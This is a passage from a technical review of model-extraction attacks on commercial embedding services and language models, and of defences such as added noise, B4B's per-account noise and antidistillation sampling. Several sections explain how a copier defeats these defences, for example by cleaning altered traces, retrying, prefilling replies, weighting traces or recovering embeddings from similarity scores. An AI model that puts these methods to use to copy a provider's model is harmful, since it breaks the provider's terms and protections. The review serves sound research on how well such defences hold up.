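Query detection looks for unusual inputs, but customers of a general encoder may reasonably send almost any picture. Detection might still catch someone who sends several altered versions of each picture. A proof-of-work defence makes customers solve a computational puzzle before they receive an answer, and sets harder puzzles for those whose queries reveal more. The usual measure of how much a query reveals relies on class probabilities, which an encoder doesn't return.

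The other two defences, watermarking and dataset inference, are meant to prove afterwards that someone copied the encoder. The versions made for classifiers depend on labels or on the boundaries between classes, so Dziedzic and colleagues had to redesign both for encoders. Even watermarks made for embeddings can fail. *RegionMarker* (2025) notes that researchers recovered and removed an early one.

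### Copying commercial text embeddings

Search software that uses text embeddings computes a vector for each document and query, then returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) copied OpenAI's and Cohere's flagship embedding models. They didn't know either model's architecture or training data and could see only the final vector for each text. Their students were versions of BERT, an openly available language model, with 110 million and 340 million parameters. A learned linear layer converted the students' vectors to the length the services returned, 3,072 numbers for OpenAI and 1,024 for Cohere.

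The students were trained with a cosine loss on up to 8.7 million web passages and search queries. The embeddings cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere, and renting a GPU for the 268 hours the larger student needed would cost about $198. Each copy therefore cost less than $300.

The next table gives the larger student's search quality scores, from 0 to 100, which are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. In the last row, the company's model had already encoded the documents, and the student encoded only the queries.

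| Test | Cohere | Copy of Cohere | OpenAI | Copy of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, similar to the training texts | 71.1 | 71.8 | 71.7 | 68.8 |
| 17 other search tasks | 52.8 | 47.1 | 52.5 | 46.7 |
| 17 other search tasks, copy encodes queries only | 52.8 | 51.9 | 52.5 | 47.4 |

On web search, the copy of Cohere's model matched the original. On other subjects both copies lost about six points, and some gaps were much larger. For example, Cohere's model scored 89.0 at finding evidence for factual claims, and its copy scored 70.7. A customer who had already paid for embeddings of a large document collection could save money by encoding new queries with the copy. For Cohere's model, this lowered average quality by less than a point.

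These copies were cheap and saved the work of developing a comparable model, but they weren't better than what a developer could build without copying. Tamber and colleagues mention a separately trained model, also based on the smaller BERT, that scored 55.1 on a related search benchmark, compared with 55.4 for OpenAI's model and 55.0 for Cohere's.

Cohere's model was easier to copy than OpenAI's. A student trained on 100,000 Cohere embeddings did better on web search than one trained on 400,000 OpenAI embeddings. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere started from a version of BERT, because it published a BERT tokenizer for the model, and they advise providers to start from a model that outsiders can't guess. A BERT starting point is a plausible explanation, but the two services also differ in vector length and other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Cohere had also published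 its embeddings of the same web passages, which would have given a copier much of the training data for free.

Two results from Tamber and colleagues bear on which loss a copier should use and how many dimensions it needs. In a smaller test, the cosine loss gave an average score of 52.1, while a contrastive loss gave 47.1 or 21.2 depending on $\tau$. Dziedzic and colleagues found the opposite with large numbers of images. Tamber and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss may do harm by pushing vectors apart when many texts are alike. They also found that the smaller student's own 768-number vectors, taken before the final linear layer, worked about as well for search as the 3,072-number vectors it produced to match OpenAI's.

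### Copying a model that connects graphs and text

A graph is a set of items and the links between them, such as scientific papers and their citations. Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025) copied a graph model called GraphCLIP in *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*. GraphCLIP has a graph encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors in the same space. To classify a paper, it compares the graph encoder's vector for the paper with the text encoder's vectors for phrases such as "a paper about deep learning", and picks the closest. It can do this for graphs and categories that were not in its training data.

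GraphCLIP's developers trained the graph encoder with a contrastive loss on graphs paired with written summaries. Xu and colleagues assumed that a copier would have no such summaries but would know and use the same text encoder, since it is public. They trained students with only a squared-error loss on the graph encoder's vectors.

They explain why this can preserve the connection to text. Suppose the student's vector is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the teacher's for every queried item, and every new item is within $\varepsilon$ of some queried item according to both models. The two models' vectors for a new item $v$ then differ by less than $3\varepsilon$, since we can go from one to the other in three steps of less than $\varepsilon$ each. If all the label vectors have length one, and $Z_s$ and $Z_t$ are the vectors of the labels that the student and the teacher choose, then

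$$s(v)\cdot Z_s - s(v)\cdot Z_t < 6\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the student can choose a different label from the teacher only when it scores the two labels within 0.06 of each other. Training the student requires no summaries, because the teacher's vectors already match the text encoder's.

The teacher had 128 million parameters and took 56 hours to train on graphics processors. A student with 2.9 million parameters trained in about two minutes, or 0.07% of that time. Xu and colleagues report that the student's accuracy was on average 0.15 percentage points lower across seven datasets, but the individual scores they list give a difference of 0.44 points. On individual datasets, the student ranged from 5 points worse than the teacher to nearly 4 points better. Although its average accuracy was close to the teacher's, its fidelity was much lower, as the two agreed on only about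 83% of items.

These results came from favourable conditions, with unlimited queries and the same graphs the teacher had trained on. When the copier used other public graphs, the same kind of student was about 2 points less accurate than the teacher. A student could also come close to the teacher with few queries if they were well chosen. On three academic datasets, a student trained on 1,000 queries from a large collection of papers scored 67.3%, compared with 68.0% for the teacher, but 1,000 queries from a medical collection gave only 53.3%.

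Xu and colleagues expect the attack to work on other models that pair a private encoder with a public text encoder, including models for images and audio. They tested only GraphCLIP, which is small by commercial standards. The 0.07% figure covers only training time, and someone copying a paid service would also have to pay for the embeddings.

### What students of several teachers inherit

Developers who can run the teacher themselves have taken feature matching furthest. In 2024, Mike Ranzinger and colleagues at Nvidia introduced AM-RADIO, which trains one image encoder on the features of several open models. According to *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026), which covers the latest version, the first teachers were DFN CLIP, which matches pictures with text; DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled pictures; and SAM, which outlines objects.

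The student computes a summary vector for the whole picture and another vector for each small patch of it. As *RADIO1D* (2026) explains, each teacher has its own adaptor head, a small network that converts the student's vectors into that teacher's format. The total loss is a weighted sum over the teachers,

$$L = \sum_t \lambda_t L_t$$

where $L_t$ is the matching loss for teacher $t$ and $\lambda_t$ sets that teacher's influence.

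The teachers can interfere with one another because they all train the same student. In the first version, SAM supplied features at a higher image resolution than the other two teachers, and the student produced different kinds of features at different resolutions. Training with all the teachers at both resolutions solved this. The developers also had to balance the teachers' contributions to the loss, because a teacher whose features vary over a wider range would otherwise dominate it.

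With these fixes, a student can combine skills that no single teacher has. *SigLino* (2025) trains one encoder to have both DINOv3's detailed image features and SigLIP2's ability to match images with text, and *Med-RADIO* (2026) combines a general medical encoder with encoders specialised for particular kinds of scan. A copier could do something similar with paid services. Tamber and colleagues trained a student on OpenAI's and Cohere's embeddings joined into one, and it averaged 57.7 on six search tests, compared with 56.7 for a student of Cohere alone and 55.0 for a student of OpenAI alone.

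Feature matching copies only the part of a teacher that computes the features. A student trained to match SAM's image encoder doesn't learn to draw outlines, because a separate component of SAM does that. A student of CLIP's image encoder still needs CLIP's text encoder to compare pictures with words, and a student that reproduces a text service's embeddings can't write text.

Even within the encoder, a good summary vector doesn't guarantee good patch vectors. *ViTok* (2026) trains the two separately for this reason. A customer who buys a single vector per picture gets no patch vectors to train on, so a copy may do poorly at tasks such as finding an object's edges. A student doesn't improve when its teachers are updated. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* describes switching to newer teachers to get a better student, and *GRAFT* (2026) criticises existing methods for assuming a fixed set of teachers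 and proposes a way to add more later.

### Adding noise and removing detail

A provider who has to return vectors can make them less exact, and Dziedzic and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to each number. When the noise averaged 10, with a standard deviation of 1, a copy's accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 66.3% to 56.9%, while an honest customer's classifier fell only from 67.1% to 65.7%. But when the noise averaged zero, the copy scored about the same as the customer's classifier at every noise level tested. Most of the protection therefore seems to have come from the constant shift of 10, which a copier could remove by subtracting each number's average across many embeddings. Dziedzic and colleagues tested only a copier who didn't adapt to the defence.

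Dubiński and colleagues also found that fixed noise affected copiers and customers about equally. Both lost less than one percentage point when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and between 15 and more than 40 points when it had a standard deviation of 10.

Rounding has a similar problem. In an embedding of 1,024 numbers scaled to a length of one, a typical entry has a magnitude of about 0.03. Rounded to two decimal places, the vector would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.996 with the original, which is close enough for most training. Rounding to one decimal place would turn most entries into zero and badly damage both the copy and the customer's search results.

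Shorter vectors also seem unlikely to stop a copier, since Tamber and colleagues' student models did about as well at search with 768 numbers as with 3,072. Customers can already choose to shorten OpenAI's embeddings, which lowers their quality somewhat. A provider that offered only short ones would lower the quality for every customer.

Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *BESA*, tested a copier who expects such defences. The copier first trains encoders on public pictures and applies each suspected defence to their outputs, which gives pairs of clean and altered vectors. One set of models learns from these pairs to recognise which defence a service uses, and another learns to turn altered vectors back into clean ones. The copier cleans the service's embeddings this way before training on them. The defence is often easy to recognise, because rounding leaves fewer digits and keeping only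 the largest entries leaves zeros.

Ren and colleagues tested this cleaning method against defences that round the vectors, add random noise or keep only the largest entries, and against pairs of these defences. Copies trained on the cleaned vectors were consistently more accurate than copies trained on the altered ones, even when the copier had not prepared for that defence. The gains were often smaller on harder images. Preparation took hours, mostly to train the models that clean the vectors, but the copier can reuse these models against other services. The experiments used small encoders and simple image datasets, so they don't show how well the method would clean a commercial service's embeddings.

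### Returning only similarity scores

Xu and colleagues suggest that a service could withhold the vectors and return only the similarity between two inputs. They didn't test this, and they leave attacks on it to future work.

A single similarity score reveals much less than an embedding, but a copier could combine many scores to recover the embedding. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions and the copier knows that two reference texts have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a new text has similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 to them, its vector must be (0.6, 0.8). With 1,024 dimensions, the copier would need about 1,024 reference texts. If it didn't know the reference vectors, it could work them out from their similarities to one another, up to a rotation that doesn't affect any similarity.

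Each embedding would then take about 1,000 scores instead of one query, or almost 9 billion scores for all 8.7 million texts in Tamber and colleagues' study. The copier would need fewer queries than scores if the service compares each query with a whole collection of the customer's documents, because it would then return many scores at once. A copier might also train directly on fewer scores and accept a weaker copy.

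With this defence, honest customers could no longer keep embeddings in their own search index or train classifiers on them, and they would have to send every comparison to the provider. For many of them, this would remove the reason to buy embeddings.

### Penalties for covering the embedding space

B4B, a defence by Dubiński and colleagues, adds more noise for customers whose queries are unusually varied, to try to harm only copiers. A customer who wants to classify clothing gets embeddings from a small region of the embedding space, while someone copying the whole encoder needs embeddings from most of it.

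The service divides the space into 4,096 regions, called buckets, by a hashing method that tends to put similar vectors in the same one. It then tracks the share $E$ of buckets that each customer's embeddings have reached. The standard deviation of the noise is

$$\sigma = \lambda\left(e^{\ln(\alpha/\lambda)\,E/\beta} - 1\right)$$

with $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.8$ in the main tests. The noise is about 0.0002 for a customer who has reached 30% of the buckets, 0.006 at 50%, 0.18 at 70% and 1 at 80%. In Dubiński and colleagues' tests, noise of around 0.5 reduced classifiers to guessing. Ordinary tasks filled less than 30% of the buckets after 50,000 queries, whereas ImageNet pictures filled about 80% after 100,000.

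To stop a copier from spreading queries over several accounts, the service also changes each account's vectors differently. In the main tests, it applied a random affine transformation, which multiplies each vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. This hardly affects a customer's classifier, but a copier using several accounts has to convert their vectors to a common form before training on them together.

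The table gives accuracy on CIFAR10, in per cent. The copiers all sent ImageNet pictures.

| User | Without B4B | With B4B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| Copier, one account, 50,000 queries | 65.2 | 35.7 |
| Copier, one account, 100,000 queries | 68.1 | 12.0 |
| Copier, two accounts, 50,000 queries each | – | 39.6 |
| Copier, six accounts, about 16,700 queries each | – | 26.6 |

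Honest customers lost less than one percentage point on every task tested. The copier with two accounts did much better than the one who sent 100,000 queries from one account, but still far worse than a copier facing no defence. Using more accounts didn't help within that budget, because the copier had to send some pictures from more than one account to learn how to convert the vectors.

These good results come from the designers' own tests, and Ren and colleagues' experiments covered only fixed changes to the vectors. A copier with a larger budget could limit each account to a narrow subject, so that no account reached many buckets and the noise stayed small. The defence would then depend mainly on the transformations. Two affine transformations of the same vector are related by another affine transformation. If the embedding has 2,048 numbers and no noise, about 2,049 suitable shared queries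 would be enough to work out that relation exactly. Dubiński and colleagues found that a binary transformation, which turns each embedding into a string of ones and zeros, was harder to convert, but it also reduced an honest customer's accuracy on CIFAR10 from 90.4% to 88.8%.

B4B also assumes that each honest customer has one fairly narrow task. A company that builds a general search engine might fill as many buckets as a copier and receive the same noise. The transformation differs between accounts, so two departments with separate accounts could not compare their embeddings. The defence therefore suits an image encoder sold for specific classification tasks better than a text-embedding service whose customers index documents on every subject.

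### Embeddings for sale and activations that stay private

Providers face these compromises only for vectors that customers need. A method like FitNets requires features from a teacher's middle layers, which a company that sells text answers can keep on its servers without affecting its customers. The company does have to be careful with logits, since someone who has full logit vectors can recover the last layer's features up to multiplication by an unknown matrix.

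Keeping the hidden layers private offers much less protection for an embedding service. Tamber and colleagues trained copies of OpenAI's and Cohere's models from their final vectors, without access to any hidden layer.

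## Tests of defences that alter the output

Like a seller of embeddings, a company that sells text can alter its outputs in the hope that they still serve readers but make poor training data. Text can be altered more freely than a vector, because a correct solution can be worded in many ways and a customer who only needs the final number may not care which wording they get.

Defences that alter the output began with classifiers. Tribhuvanesh Orekondy and colleagues proposed prediction poisoning in 2019, and in 2021 Haoyu Ma and colleagues trained "nasty teachers", classifiers that keep most of their accuracy but give misleading probabilities to the wrong classes. Both methods distort the small probabilities that make soft targets useful. A language model service that returns only sampled text already withholds those probabilities, so a defence there has to change the words.

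### How antidistillation sampling works

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes the teacher's output token by token as the teacher generates it. The provider doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a proxy student, a small model whose weights it has. The provider chooses a loss $\ell$ that measures how badly the proxy does at some task, such as reproducing correct solutions to mathematics problems.

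Suppose the proxy took one small training step on a candidate token $i$. Its loss on the task would change by an amount proportional to

$$\Delta_i = \nabla \ell \cdot \nabla \ln s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the probability the proxy gives to that token and both gradients are with respect to the proxy's weights. If $\Delta_i$ is positive, training on the token makes the proxy worse at the task. The teacher then draws its next token with probabilities proportional to

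$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\ln p_i + \lambda \Delta_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the teacher's own probability, $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary sampling.

For example, suppose the teacher gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, $\Delta$ is 0, 1 and −1 for these tokens, and $\tau$ and $\lambda$ both equal 1. The three weights are 0.6, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.1 ÷ 2.72 = 0.04. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.41, 0.56 and 0.03. The teacher now writes B more often than A, although it originally gave A twice the probability, and it rarely writes C, the token that would have helped the proxy.

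Computing $\Delta$ directly would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary, at every step. Savani and colleagues avoid this by using the symmetry of the inner product. Instead of working out how training on each token would change the loss, they work out how a change that raises the loss would alter each token's probability. They store a second copy of the proxy with its weights shifted slightly, by $\varepsilon\nabla\ell$, in the direction that makes it worse. If this damaged copy gives token $i$ the probability $s'_i$, then

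$$\Delta_i \approx \frac{\ln s'_i - \ln s_i}{\varepsilon}$$

The teacher becomes more likely to output a token if the damaged copy gives it a higher probability than the intact copy does. Each step needs only one run of each copy, which gives $\Delta$ for the whole vocabulary at once.

The tests of antidistillation sampling used the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 as the teacher. The proxy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the student was a Llama 3.2 model of the same size, so the defence had to work on a student from a different family than the proxy. The tests compared it with raising the teacher's temperature, which also spoils the traces by making them more random. Raising the temperature enough to make a student trained on the traces do worse than one not trained on them cut the teacher's own accuracy to 20%. With antidistillation sampling, the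 teacher still scored 70% when the student did that badly.

That is a better trade-off, but 70% is well below this teacher's normal score. Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and treat a loss of 20 percentage points as the most a provider could accept.

Libon and colleagues also printed some of the altered traces. One problem asks how many minutes a man spends on his dog each day. The teacher correctly works out 72, then writes "Palest", gives the answer again and fills the rest of the trace with "xD". A customer can still find the answer, but a student trained on the trace also learns to write "xD". Libon and colleagues report that such irrelevant tokens tend to appear at the start of a trace and between paragraphs. Once a repetition begins, it often continues until the reply reaches its maximum length.

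### Cleaning the text and asking again

Savani and colleagues tested a copier who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues argue that such a result means little until the evaluator specifies what the copier can do. They describe a copier by a query budget $Q$ (the number of calls), a data budget $D$ (the number of distinct prompts) and an interface profile, which lists what the service accepts, how the provider processes the reply and what it returns. They don't count work on the copier's own computers, such as cleaning the text, because the provider can't limit it.

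Separating the prompt budget from the call budget matters because a copier may struggle to write 5,000 good new problems but can easily resend the existing ones. Earlier research on extraction had usually described the copier's budget as a single number of queries.

Libon and colleagues kept the original models and training method and used 5,231 GSM8K problems. They first tested a copier who makes only 5,231 calls. A simple program collapsed runs of the same character, removed identical consecutive lines and cut repeated sequences of up to six tokens to a single occurrence. The copier can do this without knowing anything about the defence. This cleaning recovered much of the student's lost accuracy and lifted the student above the untrained baseline at every defence strength that left the teacher with at least 70% accuracy.

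Some other kinds of cleaning worked too. Libon and colleagues had GPT-4o mini list the noisy tokens in each trace for deletion. It could not add anything, and they hid the answer from it to keep the answer from being deleted. When they combined this with removing repetitions, a fall in the teacher's accuracy produced a roughly equal fall in the student's. Discarding traces with wrong answers helped only slightly, and deleting tokens that the student found improbable made the results worse when combined with removing repetitions.

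They then let the copier make more calls than it had prompts and retry a problem up to twice after a wrong answer. At the three weakest of the five defence strengths tested, a student trained with twice as many calls as prompts almost matched one trained on ordinary samples, so the defence did little more than double the copier's bill.

Libon and colleagues argue that a provider would have to allow retries, because the defence itself makes honest customers retry. If each attempt has a 70% chance of being right, a customer who keeps asking until the answer is correct needs about 1.4 attempts on average. The researchers gave the copier as many calls as such a customer would make, which they call the matched-utility budget. With this budget, the copier recovered nearly all the lost accuracy at the stronger settings, where customers have to retry most.

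Retrying requires the copier to know which answers are wrong. GSM8K comes with an answer key, but a copier who wrote new problems would need another check, such as taking the most common of several replies. Removing repetitions needs no answer key, so that part of the result applies more easily to new problems.

The last change used prefill, a feature of some services that lets a customer write the first words of the reply. Starting every reply with "First" raised the student's accuracy by about another five percentage points. Antidistillation sampling changes the teacher's choice less easily when one option already has a high probability. If the teacher in the earlier example had given A, B and C probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, the same $\Delta$ would have left A at 0.80. A fixed first word makes the teacher's probabilities for what follows more concentrated, so fewer of its choices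 change. DeepSeek offers prefill, but Anthropic removed it from Claude models starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

### Training mostly on the useful traces

A copier can also keep the text as it is and give some traces more influence than others. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, model distillation as a contest in which the teacher may depart only so far from its normal output and the student may depart only so far from the data it receives. They show that the student's best response is to weight each trace exponentially by its value. In a training batch, trace $k$ gets the weight

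$$w_k = \frac{e^{\eta v_k}}{\sum_j e^{\eta v_j}}$$

where $\eta$ controls how selective the student is and $v_k$ estimates how much training on the trace would lower the student's loss on a set of solved problems. With $\eta = 0.5$ and three traces of value 2, 0 and −2, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The value $v$ is the same kind of quantity as $\Delta$, with the sign reversed. The provider uses this quantity to make harmful tokens more common, and the copier uses it to find the traces those tokens spoiled. The copier can estimate it better because it has the real student, while the provider has only a proxy.

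Allouah and colleagues derived a defence from the same analysis. If the most instructive outputs are those that the teacher finds much more likely than the proxy does, the provider can make them rarer by mixing the two models:

$$p^{\text{released}}_i \propto p_i^{\,1-\gamma}\, s_i^{\,\gamma}$$

This method is called Product-of-Experts. Suppose the teacher gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the proxy gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The released probabilities are then 0.38, 0.43 and 0.19, so the most likely token changes from A to B. The method runs the proxy once per token, while antidistillation sampling runs it twice.

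The table gives their results with the same three models that Savani and colleagues used. Accuracies are percentages, averaged over three runs. A passive student trains on all the traces equally, while an adaptive student gives them different weights.

| Test and defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2 | 57 | 56.7 | 1.0× |
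| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.1 | 34 | 51.5 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 81.6 | 39 | 49.5 | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1.0× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 3.9× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.3× |

Weighting made almost no difference when there was no defence, so the adaptive student's advantage comes from undoing the defence rather than from a generally better way to train. On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the passive student's score by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only about 5, roughly as much as it lowered the teacher's.

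These figures may still overstate how well the defences work, because the adaptive student sent no extra queries and did not clean the traces. Allouah and colleagues tested a simple filter on a passive student, discarding traces that contained an unexpected script or a token repeated more than eight times in a row. This raised the student's accuracy by only 2.6 points for antidistillation sampling and 5.5 for Product-of-Experts. Libon and colleagues got a much larger gain from a similar approach. One likely reason is that they deleted only the repeated passages, while the filter discarded whole traces, including any sound reasoning before the noise.

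Product-of-Experts hasn't clearly beaten antidistillation sampling against an adaptive student, since the differences of 2.0 and 0.6 points are within about twice the standard error. Its advantages are speed and readability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the traces by how easily a person could check each step and gave more high scores to the traces from Product-of-Experts. A person who graded 30 of the traces without knowing their origin largely agreed with the model's grades.

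Product-of-Experts was also easier to tune than antidistillation sampling. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter proxy with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, antidistillation sampling at the same strength reduced the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K to 21%, and they had to roughly halve $\lambda$ to fix this. With Product-of-Experts at its original setting, the teacher's accuracy was still 78%.

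However, Product-of-Experts removes the knowledge that the teacher has and a small proxy model lacks, which is why customers pay for the large model. At the GSM8K setting in the table, the proxy has more weight in the mixture than the teacher. Performance fell only modestly on these two benchmarks, but they don't show what would happen on tasks that the proxy can't do at all.

### Further training after distillation

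The evaluations so far ended after the student trained on the teacher's text. A serious developer would probably continue with reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with R1. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that small students usually did best with distillation followed by reinforcement learning. Distillation let the student solve more problems when given many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made it more likely to solve them on the first attempt.

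The table shows whether reinforcement learning (RL) helped a student recover from antidistillation sampling. It gives the student's average accuracy, in per cent, on three mathematics benchmarks before and after RL. The percentages in the first column are the relative loss in the teacher's accuracy.

| Teacher's traces | Qwen 0.5B, before RL | Qwen 0.5B, after RL | Llama 3B, before RL | Llama 3B, after RL |
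|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Unaltered | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Altered, teacher loses 10% | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Altered, teacher loses 30% | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Altered, teacher loses 86% | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

For the Qwen student, reinforcement learning completely reversed the damage done by the two milder settings. Javaheri and colleagues take this as their main evidence that the defence can fail. But reinforcement learning also removed almost all the benefit of distillation, since the student trained on unaltered traces finished only 0.3 points above one trained without the teacher. Because the copier gained almost nothing even from unaltered traces, this experiment can't show that the defence failed to protect them.

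The Llama results are more informative because unaltered traces did help that student, by 3.6 points after reinforcement learning. Altered traces left it 2 to 3 points below a student that had skipped distillation. The defence therefore still worked after reinforcement learning in the one case where unaltered traces helped, so the result for the attack is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Javaheri and colleagues reply that the altered traces may simply amount to a worse teacher. That may be true, but honest customers would have to use the same worse teacher, and the authors consider even a 10% relative loss too large for a company to deploy the defence.

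They didn't clean or weight the traces before training the Llama student. Each step worked well on its own against the same defence, so a copier who combined both with reinforcement learning would probably do better than the table shows. None of the three groups has tried this combination.

### Designs that have met only a naive copier

The other published designs for language models have had much less scrutiny. Libon and colleagues reviewed them in June 2026 and found that each had been tested only against a copier who asks every question once and trains on the unfiltered replies.

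Some of these designs change the model. According to Allouah and colleagues, DOGe, a 2025 method by Pingzhi Li and colleagues, retrains the teacher's final layer to make its outputs differ as much as possible from a proxy student's. Hao Fang and colleagues (2026) instead learn a matrix that transforms the teacher's logits, without changing its layers. They choose the matrix using conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another when a third is known. They tested the defence against a copier who can see log-probabilities, which give more information than plain text, but not against one who adapts to the defence.

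Other defences rewrite the reasoning trace after the teacher has finished it. PART, which Ding, Cui and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes self-talk such as "hmm" and "wait". Libon and colleagues did the reverse as an attack, inserting such phrases into traces altered by antidistillation sampling. This worked little better than removing repetitions alone, but the result doesn't show how well a student would learn from traces rewritten by PART.

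Another weakness is that a copier who recognises a defence can try to remove it. TraceGuard, a 2026 design by Max Hartman and colleagues, addresses this, and the researchers tested whether an observer could recognise its altered traces. Traces that look normal would be harder to clean by deleting repetitions, but they might not stop a copier who weights traces by their effect on the student, because that method doesn't require recognising what is wrong with a trace.

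The most striking published results come from a 2026 rewriting method by Xinhang Ma and colleagues. According to Allouah and colleagues, it raised the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K from 88.8% to 91.6% and reduced a Llama student's from 57.7% to 8.6%. But when Allouah and colleagues examined the rewritten training data that Ma's group had published, they found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to 2, and that nearly 72% of the rewrites had five words or fewer.

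A student can't learn to reason from two words, so this defence works mostly by withholding the trace. It should have the same weakness as hiding the trace, because a copier can have another model write new reasoning for the correct answers. Allouah and colleagues measured only the length of the traces, so they did not test whether the new reasoning would restore the student's accuracy.

Companies may already use defences like these. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which revealed a feature that silently adds invented tools to the model's instructions. A copier who recorded sessions with this feature on could train a student model on tools that don't exist.

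### Paraphrases, planted errors and shorter answers

The methods above need a proxy student or extra training. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared simpler measures that a provider could apply to finished replies: paraphrasing them, replacing some correct ones with plausible wrong ones, limiting their length, and removing the reasoning. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, and each student was a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model trained on 10,000 replies to prompts about mathematics, programming and general tasks.

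The next table shows six of the nine settings. The mathematics (MATH500) and programming (HumanEval+) scores are percentages, and the conversation score (MT-Bench) runs from 1 to 10. The last column shows how much the teacher's own mathematics score fell, which is the loss of quality for an honest customer.

| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Student, conversation | Teacher's relative loss in mathematics |
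|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | – |
| Moderate paraphrase | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 0% |
| Strongest paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 8% |
| 30% of replies wrong | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 24% |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 13% |
| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 4% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 84% |

Planted errors seem to offer the worst trade-off between protecting the model and serving customers. Customers who asked for mathematics got almost a quarter fewer correct answers, while the student's mathematics score hardly changed. Jiang had the teacher write the wrong solutions in its usual style to make them hard to spot. A copier who could check answers would discard many of the wrong ones and train a better student.

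Paraphrasing had no consistent effect, and the strongest version produced the best student in mathematics and conversation. The paraphraser was a copy of the student's base model, so it may have reworded the teacher's solutions in a way that was easy for the student to learn. A paraphraser from an unrelated model family would be a fairer test.

Removing the reasoning was the only change that made a large difference, but that result is hard to interpret. The program stripped the reasoning from replies the teacher had already written, so correct answers should have stayed correct, yet the teacher's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. Jiang attributes this to the loss of the reasoning, but such a large fall suggests that the stripping often removed or damaged the answer too. If so, the student trained partly on broken answers, and the experiment overstates the effect of hiding sound reasoning.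 In Zhang and colleagues' study, the same base model fell only to 61.0% on MATH500 after training on R1's final answers, though those answers were often worked solutions.

The comparison has another weakness. Jiang measured each defence against a student trained on unaltered replies, which scored 67.8% in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues recorded 71.2% for the same base model before any such training. The two groups may have tested differently, but distillation seems to have brought this student little or no gain in mathematics. Scores close to 67.8% are therefore weak evidence that a defence failed, because there may have been little or no gain for it to remove.

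### How bad a useful answer can be as training data

There is a general reason to doubt that such defences can work at all. Jiang argues that if an altered reply is still correct and means the same thing, a student model should learn about as much from it as from the original. Jiang bases this on an observation from one pair of models and does not claim to have proved it. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a request for a mathematical proof, which may come from a researcher writing a paper or from a copier building a training set. Leaving out steps would harm both.

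The argument doesn't fully hold, because readers and student models use text differently. A reader can skip a column of "xD" and take the answer, but a student model is trained to imitate every token. Antidistillation sampling exploits this difference, and it works against a copier who trains on the outputs unfiltered. However, a copier can often use a program to remove the text that a reader would skip.

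A signal that no reader could see would be harder to delete. Experiments on subliminal learning show that such signals exist. The mathematics behind them is close to that of antidistillation sampling, since both depend on the inner product of two gradients. But the signals work best between models with the same starting weights, and a provider can't choose the copier's base model. Javaheri and colleagues also expect defences that depend on subtle patterns in the wording to fail once someone rephrases the text, as many watermarks do.

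The adaptive tests give a rough measure of how much more these defences harm the student than the teacher. On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the scores of the teacher and the adaptive student by about 5 points each, and Product-of-Experts lowered the teacher's by about 6 and the student's by about 7. Libon and colleagues also found roughly equal losses after two kinds of cleaning. On MATH the students lost a little more than the teachers, though the figures there are noisier. All these students had 3 billion parameters and were learning mathematics, so the results could be different for larger models or other skills.

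Whether a provider can alter a model's output without much harm to customers probably depends on what they are buying. A customer who wants only a number doesn't need the working, so the provider can spoil or remove it with little harm to them. But when a customer buys a program, a proof or an explanation, the working is what they are buying. None of Jiang's nine defences brought the student's programming score below 89.0%, and Jiang suggests this is because code contains its own solution method.

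A defence that lowers the quality of the provider's answers as much as it lowers the quality of the copy is a bad trade for the provider. It gives every customer worse answers to hinder one copier, who can put some effort into cleaning them. A provider could limit the damage by altering only the answers it sends to accounts it suspects, but the defence would then depend on identifying the right accounts.

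## Statistical tests of whether one model was trained on another

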